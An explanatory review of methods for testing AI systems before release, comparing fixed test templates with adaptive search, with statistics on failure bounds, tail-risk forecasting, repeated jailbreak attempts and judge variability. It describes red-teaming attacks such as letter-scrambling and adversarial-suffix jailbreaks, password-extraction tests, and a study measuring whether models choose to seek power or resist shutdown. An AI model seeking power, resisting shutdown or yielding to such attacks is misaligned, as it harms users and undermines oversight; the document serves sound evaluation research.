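# Fixed test templates versus adaptive search in testing AI systems before release

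## Test templates, repeated sampling and adaptive search

Before a company releases an AI system, testers look for inputs that make it fail. They can write a fixed set of inputs in advance and submit it to every system, or they can use each result to choose the next input. Either way, they try only a small fraction of the inputs the system will receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while language models in public use process billions a day.

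Suppose an airline wants to put a customer-service assistant on its website. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment for this case. The assistant is a language model with a written policy, a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and software tools for booking, changing and cancelling flights. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a successor of that environment and focuses on one rule, that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. If a customer has two unflown business-class flights in the same reservation, the assistant may move both to economy but must refuse to move only one. If it agrees to move only one, its tools change a real booking, and the airline may not be able to undo the damage.

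### Target, tester model and judge

The assistant under test is called the target. If a second language model writes the customer's messages, it is called the tester model. The judge decides whether the target's behaviour counts as a failure. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles, which it calls Challenger, Target and Judge, to study each one individually. AI companies also separate them. In Petri, a testing tool Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios for the target and a separate model scores the transcripts. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

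A judge can be a person, a program or a model. Yao and colleagues use a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes permit. The comparison is fast and requires no subjective judgment, but it misses some violations. For example, an assistant still passes if it breaks the policy by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm. Lin and colleagues instead give the transcript and written criteria to a language model, which returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

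Model judges need checking. When Zhang and colleagues had other models review their judge's work, the reviewers mostly agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts but agreed less consistently with its severity scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The guide mostly covers capability tests and does not address adversarial testing, but this advice applies to adversarial testing too.

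The test budget is the number of queries, dialogues or hours available to the testers. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had 126 statements about how an assistant should behave and 91 instructions for altering a test, such as leaving out information the assistant needs. That makes 11,466 possible pairs. One run could try 400 of them, about 3.5%, so the researchers needed a procedure for choosing which to try.

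### What each test may depend on

Testing methods differ in how much the target's answers can influence the tests that follow.

| Method | What testers fix in advance | What the target's answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Static replay | Every prompt | Nothing |
| Repeated sampling of stored prompts | Every prompt and the number of outputs for each | Nothing |
| Templates with randomly filled slots | The sentence, the word lists and the rule for drawing from them | Nothing |
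| Scripted dialogue | Every user message and its place in the order | Nothing on the user's side |
| Reacting simulated user | The customer's identity, wishes and knowledge | The next message in the same dialogue |
| Adaptive search | The aim, the budget and usually some starting material | The choice of later tests |

In static replay, the airline keeps a file of customer requests, submits each one once and scores the answers. Every version of the assistant gets the same file, so versions are easy to compare. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse harmful requests, collected 20 outputs per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single output matched the majority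 verdict of the 20 only 92.5% of the time, so a test with one output per prompt would mislabel about one prompt in thirteen.

Repeated sampling deals with this by drawing many outputs for each prompt. If the assistant wrongly grants the cabin change in 2 outputs out of 200, the estimate for that prompt is 1%. Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability, and they found that many prompts which look harmless on a single try have a small one that is not zero. (They also use these probabilities to forecast failures at much larger volumes of use.)

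To add new questions rather than more outputs, testers can write a template, which is a sentence with slots and a list of words for each slot. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the practice from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy*. They turned "I didn't love the food" into a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing, and filled it with every combination from their lists. A commercial program for recognising sentiment failed 76.4% of its negation tests. For the airline, the slots might hold the flight, the reservation number and the cabin class.

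A template limits what a test can contain, but testers still have to choose which combinations to run. When there are too many to run them all, testers usually draw some at random, but they can also search for difficult ones. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) filled the slots in templates for mathematical, financial and engineering problems both at random and by searching for the values on which a given model performed worst. The search produced drops in performance up to five times larger than random sampling did, though the models tested were open models that are now fairly old.

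A scripted dialogue extends the stored prompt to several turns. In Lin and colleagues' cabin-class test, the customer's first message gives her user ID and asks the assistant to look up the reservation. In the second, she asks whether one flight can be changed to economy while the other stays in business. The test program sends both messages in order whatever the assistant replies, so any question the assistant asks in between goes unanswered.

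Some testers record the user's side of a real or simulated conversation and replay it to a different model. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this affects the verdict, using cases where one model passed and another failed, each in its own live conversation with a simulated user. When the failing model received the user messages recorded with the passing one, 45.8% of the verdicts flipped to a pass. When the passing model received the messages recorded with the failing one, 54.2% flipped to a fail. Only 3.6% flipped when a model received messages from its own earlier run, so recorded messages evidently depend a good deal on the model that first answered them.

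A simulated user avoids the problem by writing each message after reading the target's reply. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the simulated user sees what a customer would see, but not the assistant's private reasoning, its tool calls or the database. The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) combine explicit rules for parts of the customer's behaviour with a language model that improvises the rest.

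Testers can run the same simulated customer many times. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring the results with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the success rate is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, about 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the group's retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

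The simulated customer is a language model and makes mistakes. *AURA* (2025) reviewed 50 of the airline conversations from *τ-bench* and found 11 in which the customer didn't follow its instructions, for example by leaving out details. Such errors don't always invalidate a test, but a tester who counts failures without reading transcripts may blame the assistant for them.

In adaptive search, unlike the methods described so far, the tester uses the results of past dialogues to choose the next test. Lin and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, a procedure that favours options that have worked well while still trying those that have rarely been tried. If leaving out a required detail has often caused the assistant to fail, the algorithm picks the instruction to leave one out more often.

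A testing method can adapt within a dialogue without adapting between dialogues, and vice versa. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* reacts to every reply but carries nothing over to the next conversation. The algorithm in *AdaT²* learns from each verdict, but every test it selects is a fixed script. Before writing those tests, Lin and colleagues explore the assistant in conversations that adapt in both ways. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods differently, counting a simulated user that only reads earlier replies as "offline" and reserving "online" for tester models that learn from the target's answers to their own attempts.

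In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) measured how much learning between dialogues adds when the simulated user already reacts to the model's replies within each one. They tried to get Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to encourage self-harm, and a judge scored how strongly it did so. One reacting dialogue per scenario gave a mean score of 23.5%. Taking the best of eight independent dialogues gave 51.0%. Revising the approach between rounds, with the same amount of computation as the eight dialogues, gave 66.2%. In this comparison, most of the gain came from trying more often, and the rest came from learning between dialogues.

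### How often a system fails, and whether it can

The airline might want to know how often its assistant will mishandle a cabin request, and also whether a user can talk the assistant into breaking the rule at all, and how. These aims call for different tests, which is a good reason to follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and settle the purpose before running any.

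To estimate a rate, testers need conversations that resemble those of real customers, in realistic proportions, including ones where nothing goes wrong. When they are looking for failures instead, they should run as few of those as possible. One transcript is enough to prove that the assistant can break the rule, but testers need several failures with something in common to learn how it does so. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one input with a wrong output, from a failure mode, which is a pattern that recurs across related inputs.

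Confusion starts when a number from one kind of test is used for the other kind's purpose. If a search makes the assistant fail in 30 of 100 dialogues, the airline cannot directly infer what share of its customers will encounter a failure, because the search was designed to find failures. Zhang and colleagues say their own results describe what their method discovers and do not estimate how common failures are in use.

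### What a clean run proves

Suppose the testers draw m conversations independently from one source, and let p be the probability that a conversation from that source ends in failure. One test passes with probability 1 − p. Because the tests are independent, all m pass with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of seeing at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If the assistant mishandles one request in a hundred, 50 tests have about a 40% chance of revealing at least one failure, and 300 tests have about a 95% chance. If it mishandles one in a thousand, 300 tests have a 26% chance.

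If all m tests pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is roughly 3/m for large m because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred clean tests therefore put p below about 1% with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if p were 1% or more, fewer than one such run in twenty would come out clean.

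The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as more prompts are tested without a failure. According to the calculations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 such prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. The largest of the eight test suites reviewed there has 2,100 prompts. A test of 520 prompts with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174.

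All of this holds only for inputs drawn from the same source in the same way. If the 300 conversations came from a template in which every customer is polite and writes in English, the 1% applies only to polite customers writing in English. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe.

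Tests may also not be independent of one another. Suppose an assistant always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. Testing it on 300 different prompts, drawn at random, would almost certainly expose the fault. Thirty prompts with ten outputs each also make 300 tests, but they would miss the fault 21% of the time, because each prompt gives the same result all ten times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises this problem about results that AI developers have published, including one based on repeated runs of a single task, which cannot replace the same number of independent trials.

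The formula does not apply to an adaptive search. The tester changes the source of the tests as results come in, so there is no single p to bound. How much 300 failed attempts prove then depends on how good the search was.

Advocates of fixed templates want to write the tests in advance and sample from them repeatedly, so that the number of failures has a clear interpretation and two systems can be given the same test. Advocates of adaptive search want to choose new tests based on earlier results, because a list written in advance covers only the failures that somebody thought of. A third approach is to fix the rules of the search beforehand but leave the questions open. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides the statistics for this approach, using measures of evidence that limit the risk of a false alarm however the tester picks the next test.

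## The case for fixed templates

Suppose two companies each offer the airline an assistant, and the airline submits the same 1,000 customer requests to both. The first assistant mishandles 100 and the second mishandles 80. Because the requests are the same, the airline can compare the assistants one request at a time. Say both fail on 75 requests, the first alone fails on 25 and the second alone fails on 5. The 75 shared failures cancel out, and the gap of two percentage points has a standard error of about 0.5 points, which makes it good evidence that the second assistant handles requests of this kind better. If each assistant had received its own random sample of requests, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, and the airline couldn't have told the same gap from chance.

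An adaptive search loses this advantage because it adjusts to each assistant, so the two soon get different questions. If it finds 30 failures in the first and 10 in the second, the second may be safer, or the search may have pursued questions that exposed few of its failures. To rule that out, the airline would have to show that the search worked equally well on both.

A stored test also lets other people check the result. A regulator or a customer can submit the same file with the same settings and should get roughly the same failure rate. Someone who starts an adaptive search afresh will probably end up with different transcripts. (Developers can train on a published file, of course, and then it may stop finding faults.)

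Testers who draw their prompts from a known source can also say what the failure rate refers to and put an upper bound on it when they find no failures. Jones and colleagues point out that search has errors of its own. An optimiser can find failures so rare that no user would run into them, and can miss common ones if it varies the wrong part of the input or stops before it reaches the worst case.

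One objection is that 1,000 requests are very few when the assistant will receive hundreds of thousands. Two groups have tried to answer it by forecasting what would happen with more requests than they tested. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be when users send many more prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many prompts will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps repeating them.

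### Forecasting the worst prompt

An assistant that passes all 1,000 tests gets the same verdict on each, but some requests may have come much closer than others to causing a failure. Each request's elicitation probability measures how close it came.

Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test. In most of their experiments, they pick one specific harmful answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, which takes a single pass through the model. They then use only the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest value is a rough estimate of Q(100), and the highest is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). The worst prompt among 100,000 should have a probability near Q(100,000), which the test is too small to show directly.

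To get there, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the largest values in big samples will follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. Under it, if S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at the top end:

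log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. For n prompts, it sets S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and then converts that score back to a probability.

Some invented numbers show what the line does. Say one airline request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. In powers of ten these are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so ten times as many requests shrank the exponent from 3 to 2, or by a third. On a straight line every further factor of ten shrinks it by a third again, to 4/3 and then to 8/9. The worst request among 10,000 should therefore fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst among 100,000 about 13% of the time. (The real method uses ten points, since two would be far too sensitive to chance.)

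The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability, p, exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one output goes wrong when each of n prompts gets a single output. That chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, and it can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.003% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 95%.

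To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote about 100,000 prompts without seeing how the target responded. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and the base models behind them. The researchers divided the prompts into small test sets and large simulated deployments, so they knew the true value for each forecast. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the true worst-case probability.

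Across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The other 28% of the forecasts appear to have been very far off. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been wrong by a full factor of ten, the rest would need to be wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the overall error up to 1.7.

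The direction of the error matters too, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe system. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so their method errs on the side of caution. But a developer who treated its forecasts as upper limits would still be wrong about a third of the time.

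A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the probability of one exact answer is a narrow measure. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, and 500 where successes were scarce. They were most interested in cases where no test prompt worked more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

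They also tested the method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose that option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it is free to act.

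### When the forecast is too low

In all of these experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source. The same is true of *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which reports reliable forecasts for 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. The study used a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk on the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides, and the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one.

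Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave Jones and colleagues' method a harder test. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for every model. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050 others from the same random split, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

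They trace errors like this to two assumptions. The scores must keep following the straight line well beyond the range of the test, and the test must contain every kind of prompt that will produce the highest scores in use. Random noise in the top ten scores usually raises the forecast, but leaving out one of these kinds of prompt lowers it, sometimes by a lot.

This gap can arise even when the airline samples its tests from real traffic. Suppose one customer in 50,000 phrases the cabin request in a way that nearly always makes the assistant break the rule. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including such a customer, while 100,000 requests have an 86% chance. The ten highest scores in the 1,000-request test will almost certainly come from other customers, so the forecast will be far too low even if those scores lie on a perfect line.

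The problem gets worse if the source of prompts changes after release. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a model instructed never to reveal a password. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that, for any large enough number of prompts, two sources can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart.

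Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary customers. It helps less with attackers, who may change their prompts once they see what the model refuses. The experiments on misuse assume that attackers don't do this.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires scores for sets of prompts as large as the deployment it simulates, so it is worthwhile mainly for developers who expect to make many forecasts from small tests.

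### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the same request again, either unchanged or with small random changes. Feng and colleagues define the attack success rate, ASR@N, as the share of prompts that succeed at least once within N attempts. They want to measure it at a small number of attempts, n, and use that to predict it at a much larger N.

Let θ be the probability that one attempt on a given prompt succeeds. The prompt survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To find the share of all prompts that survive, one has to know how θ varies from prompt to prompt. Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Depending on the parameters, most prompts may be nearly hopeless for the attacker, nearly certain to work or somewhere in between. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over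 this distribution gives, for large N:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), where the gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-whole numbers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived the same law for models that make repeated attempts at a problem. The exponent α is smaller when prompts are more densely concentrated near θ = 0. After many attempts, the easy prompts have all succeeded and only those with a tiny θ remain. The more of these there are, the more slowly the remaining share falls.

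Feng and colleagues estimate α and β from the number of successes on each prompt, by finding the values that make the observed counts most likely. Their best estimator doesn't need C. Dividing the law at N attempts by the law at n attempts makes C cancel, and the result is:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

They call this the anchored estimator because it starts from a success rate that the testers have measured. Suppose 40% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The other 60% have not yet succeeded. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, so after 1,000 attempts about 30% have still not succeeded and about 70% have. If α were 0.8, about 90% would have succeeded by then. Testers therefore can't reliably predict the success rate at one number of attempts from the rate at another unless they also know α.

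Feng and colleagues checked the estimator on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. They tested all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now fairly old) and two judges. Each request received 10,000 attempts, so they knew the true rate at 1,000 attempts. Using only 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimator missed that rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

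The baseline does badly because it treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate. A prompt that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The baseline then predicts that it will never succeed, though an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The Beta model accounts for such prompts by estimating from the whole set how many there are likely to be.

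In the experiments, the ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. By 15 attempts the scrambling attack was ahead. At 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to one of the judges. A fair comparison of systems therefore needs a fixed number of attempts as well as the same file of prompts, and a ranking of attacks or systems at one attempt may not hold when an attacker can make a thousand.

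Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, though most only slightly. The largest miss, a forecast of 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%, came from a combination in which the Beta distribution fitted the data only marginally. The fit was acceptable in nine combinations and failed outright in two. The Beta model also implies that every prompt will succeed eventually, which is wrong if, say, a filter blocks some requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version with an extra parameter for the share of unbreakable prompts, so that the success rate levels off below 100%.

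*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives a way to find out how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the Beta assumption. In the earlier example, 60% of prompts survived 100 attempts. This could happen if 40% of the prompts succeed every time and the rest never do, and then the success rate would stay at 40% however many attempts were made. It could also happen if every prompt has the same success probability of about 0.5% per attempt, and then 99.4% of them would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Both cases fit the 40% success rate at 100 attempts, and the forecast of 70% lies between them.

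The number of successes on each prompt narrows this range considerably. In the first case every prompt would show either 0 or 100 successes, and in the second nearly all would show a handful or none. But Singh and Singh prove that the counts don't, in general, narrow the range to a single value. With n attempts per prompt, the counts determine the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^n across the prompts, and nothing more. Different distributions of θ can share all of these averages and still give different success rates after more than n attempts. Testing more prompts makes these averages more precise, but only more attempts per prompt can add the averages of higher powers.

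They measured the gap on public data in which Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. The same statistics apply to safety tests, with a successful attack in place of a correct solution. For the larger model on one mathematics set, the results of 16 attempts per problem were consistent with 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%. These ranges assume that the tester knows the distribution of counts exactly, so a real test with a hundred or so prompts would leave more doubt. Still, they suggest that the 100 attempts Feng and colleagues used are far safer to extrapolate from than 16.

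Singh and Singh also fitted the Beta model to the same data. In three of the four cases it overestimated the share of unsolved problems, for example 8.7% where the best estimate was 6.6%. For an attack, the same error would underestimate the risk by a couple of percentage points. Most of Feng and colleagues' errors were also underestimates of risk. In the fourth case, one problem was very hard and all the others were fairly easy. The model forecast that only 0.001% would remain unsolved, when the best estimate was 0.2%, because a smooth curve fitted to many easy problems could not account for one hard exception.

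Like the forecast of the worst prompt, this forecast depends on the source tested. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack method, target and judge. Across their twelve combinations, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. The forecast covers an attacker who repeats the tested attack a thousand times, but is of little use for one who switches to another attack after the first hundred refusals.

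### What testers can compare

The first advantage of a fixed test is that it allows comparison, which depends on the judge as well as the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five safety benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scoring protocol, which consists of a judge model, its instructions, its scale and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They collected one answer to every prompt from each of 13 open models, then scored all the answers with all five protocols.

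The same answers could be rated safe or unsafe depending on the protocol. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, because its judge counts almost any answer as a failure. The other four protocols rated between about 12% and 45% of those answers as unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench, whose judge checks for specific harmful details.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped the protocol while holding the prompts fixed, then did the reverse. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the protocol changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The protocol had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, though the researchers call the result suggestive because the sample is small. The result also doesn't show that the choice of prompts matters little in general, because all five prompt sets grew out of similar policies.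 They are probably more alike than a set about airline bookings and a set about chemical weapons would be.

Rankings were more consistent across benchmarks than rates were, at least at the two ends. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved around much more, and one that had been fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

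The airline's comparison of two assistants is still valid, since both received the same requests and were scored by the same judge. But the airline can't compare its 8% failure rate with the 5% that another company reports from a different test. It should also check whether the choice of judge determines which assistant does better. This takes little extra work with a fixed test, because a second judge can score the saved answers without any new conversations.

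In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) set the rule that a score holds only for a fixed set of scenarios, scoring guide, tester model, judge, sampling settings and number of runs, and that changing any of these makes a new test. Using eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, in which a tester model writes the user's messages as the conversation goes on, they measured how much of the variation in scores was due to each model. Their statistic looks at each factor after setting the others aside, so the shares needn't add up to one. The share was 0.52 for the model being tested, 0.28 for the tester model and 0.25 for the judge.

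The more capable judges differed mostly in how bad they rated an answer, and much less in which target they scored higher or which failures they rated severe. Much of that difference cancels out when testers report the gap between two targets scored by the same judge. Testers still need a capable judge, because the smallest one, with 4 billion parameters, passed or rated as minor 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated severe. Changing the tester model was a bigger problem, because it changed how the targets compared as well as the level of the scores. Stored prompts eliminate that source of variation.

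Even with everything fixed, one run is not enough. For targets with their safety training intact, a single run's score typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging nine runs reduced the gap to 0.9 points, though an average of nine of the same ten runs is bound to be close to the average of all ten. Gautam and colleagues then used their method to compare two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in the Norwegian public sector. Which model was safer depended on the category of scenario and on how they measured risk.

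## The case for adaptive search

An assistant's failures tend to cluster in certain scenarios. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) collected 824 test conversations across 70 airline scenarios from *τ-bench*, with GPT-4o as the assistant. It never failed in 24 of the scenarios, though it attempted each at least six times. Testers who run every scenario equally often would use about a third of their runs on those 24. Advocates of adaptive search would run each scenario a few times, then use the remaining runs on the scenarios where the assistant has failed.

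Suppose the airline sorts customer requests into ten categories, such as refunds, baggage and cabin changes, and can run 1,000 tests. The assistant fails on 20% of cabin changes and on 0.5% of requests in each of the other nine categories, but the airline doesn't know this. If it runs 100 tests per category, it should find about 25 failures. If it instead starts with 20 tests per category, it should find about four failures in cabin changes and about one in all the other categories together. If it then runs the remaining 800 tests on cabin changes, it should find about 160 more, for a total of about 165.

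The two tests recorded failure rates of 2.5% and 16.5% for the same assistant. If cabin changes make up 1% of real requests, about 0.7% of customer requests will fail. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen tests may stop representing the full benchmark, so scores need correcting.

The airline learns more about the weak category. It has about 160 transcripts in which to look for the cause, and the last 800 tests measure the failure rate for cabin changes with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 tests. It learns less about the other nine categories, because 20 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 14%, while 100 clean tests rule out anything above 3%. There is also a 1.2% chance that cabin changes pass all of their first 20 tests, in which case the airline runs the other 800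 tests elsewhere.

### From aircraft to language models

Engineers who test aviation software took up adaptive search early because the failures they look for are so rare that random simulation hardly ever produces one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The paper defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

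A search program controlled the random parts of the simulation, such as how the pilots flew when they had no instructions from the system. It tried to maximise this total:

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + (R if the aircraft nearly collide, −d if they don't)

Each p is the probability density of the random event that the program chose at one step, R is a fixed reward and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The term −d gives an unsuccessful attempt a higher score the nearer it came to a failure. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so among sequences that end in a near-collision, the most likely one gets the highest total. Likelihood matters because a simulated pilot who flies wildly enough can defeat any warning system, and developers learn little from that.

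The program searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues gave the search and random simulation equal computing time, and random simulation found no near-collisions. With three aircraft, the search found a flaw the developers already knew about. The system coordinates one pair of aircraft at a time, deciding which climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages and none moves out of the way.

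Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems, which fixed tests are otherwise better suited to do. They ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulations and rewarded the program for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and, with the roles reversed, 39 that happened only with TCAS. These counts favour ACAS X, as do large random simulations. The comparison still depends on the search working equally well in both directions, but each search took both systems into account.

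*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) applied adaptive stress testing to software that computes an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. In 5,000 runs, the search found 4,394 failures and random sampling found 5. The developers' usual method, which takes routes from a stored database, found none. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, traces the technique from aircraft software to self-driving cars and language models. *ASTPrompter* (2024) kept the original aim of finding likely failures. It trained one language model to draw unsafe text out of another, favoring wording that could plausibly occur.

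### One round of a search

To search the airline's assistant, a program counts the tests and failures in each category of request and uses these counts to pick a category. The tester model then writes a new request in that category, usually after reading earlier requests and their results. The assistant responds, the judge gives a verdict, and the program updates the counts. The process repeats until the budget runs out.

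Choosing the category is the hard part. If the program always chose the one with the highest failure rate so far, a few lucky passes could keep it from ever returning to a category where the system is weak. Two standard rules guard against this.

The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for categories with few tests:

score = f/k + c × √(ln N / k)

Here k is the number of tests run so far in the category, f is the number of those that failed, N is the number run so far in all categories, and c sets the size of the bonus. The program tests the category with the highest score. After the first 200 tests in the example, cabin changes have 4 failures in 20. With c = 1, they score 0.20 + 0.51 = 0.71, while a category with no failures in 20 tests scores 0.51, so the program tests cabin changes next. Their bonus shrinks with every test, and after about 33 more at the same failure rate they drop below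 the categories with no failures, so the program returns to those. Setting c to 1 is cautious, because cabin changes would get only about 400 of the 1,000 tests. A smaller c would give them more, at a greater risk of overlooking another weak category.

Thompson sampling relies on chance instead of a bonus. The program represents what it knows about each category's failure rate with a Beta distribution:

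θ ~ Beta(1 + f, 1 + k − f)

In each round, the program draws one random value of θ for every category and tests the category with the highest draw. For cabin changes, with 4 failures in 20 tests, θ has the distribution Beta(5, 17), with a mean of 23%. For a category with no failures in 20 tests, the distribution is Beta(1, 21), with a mean of 4.5%. A draw for the category with no failures beats a draw for cabin changes about 2.4% of the time, so the program still tests it occasionally.

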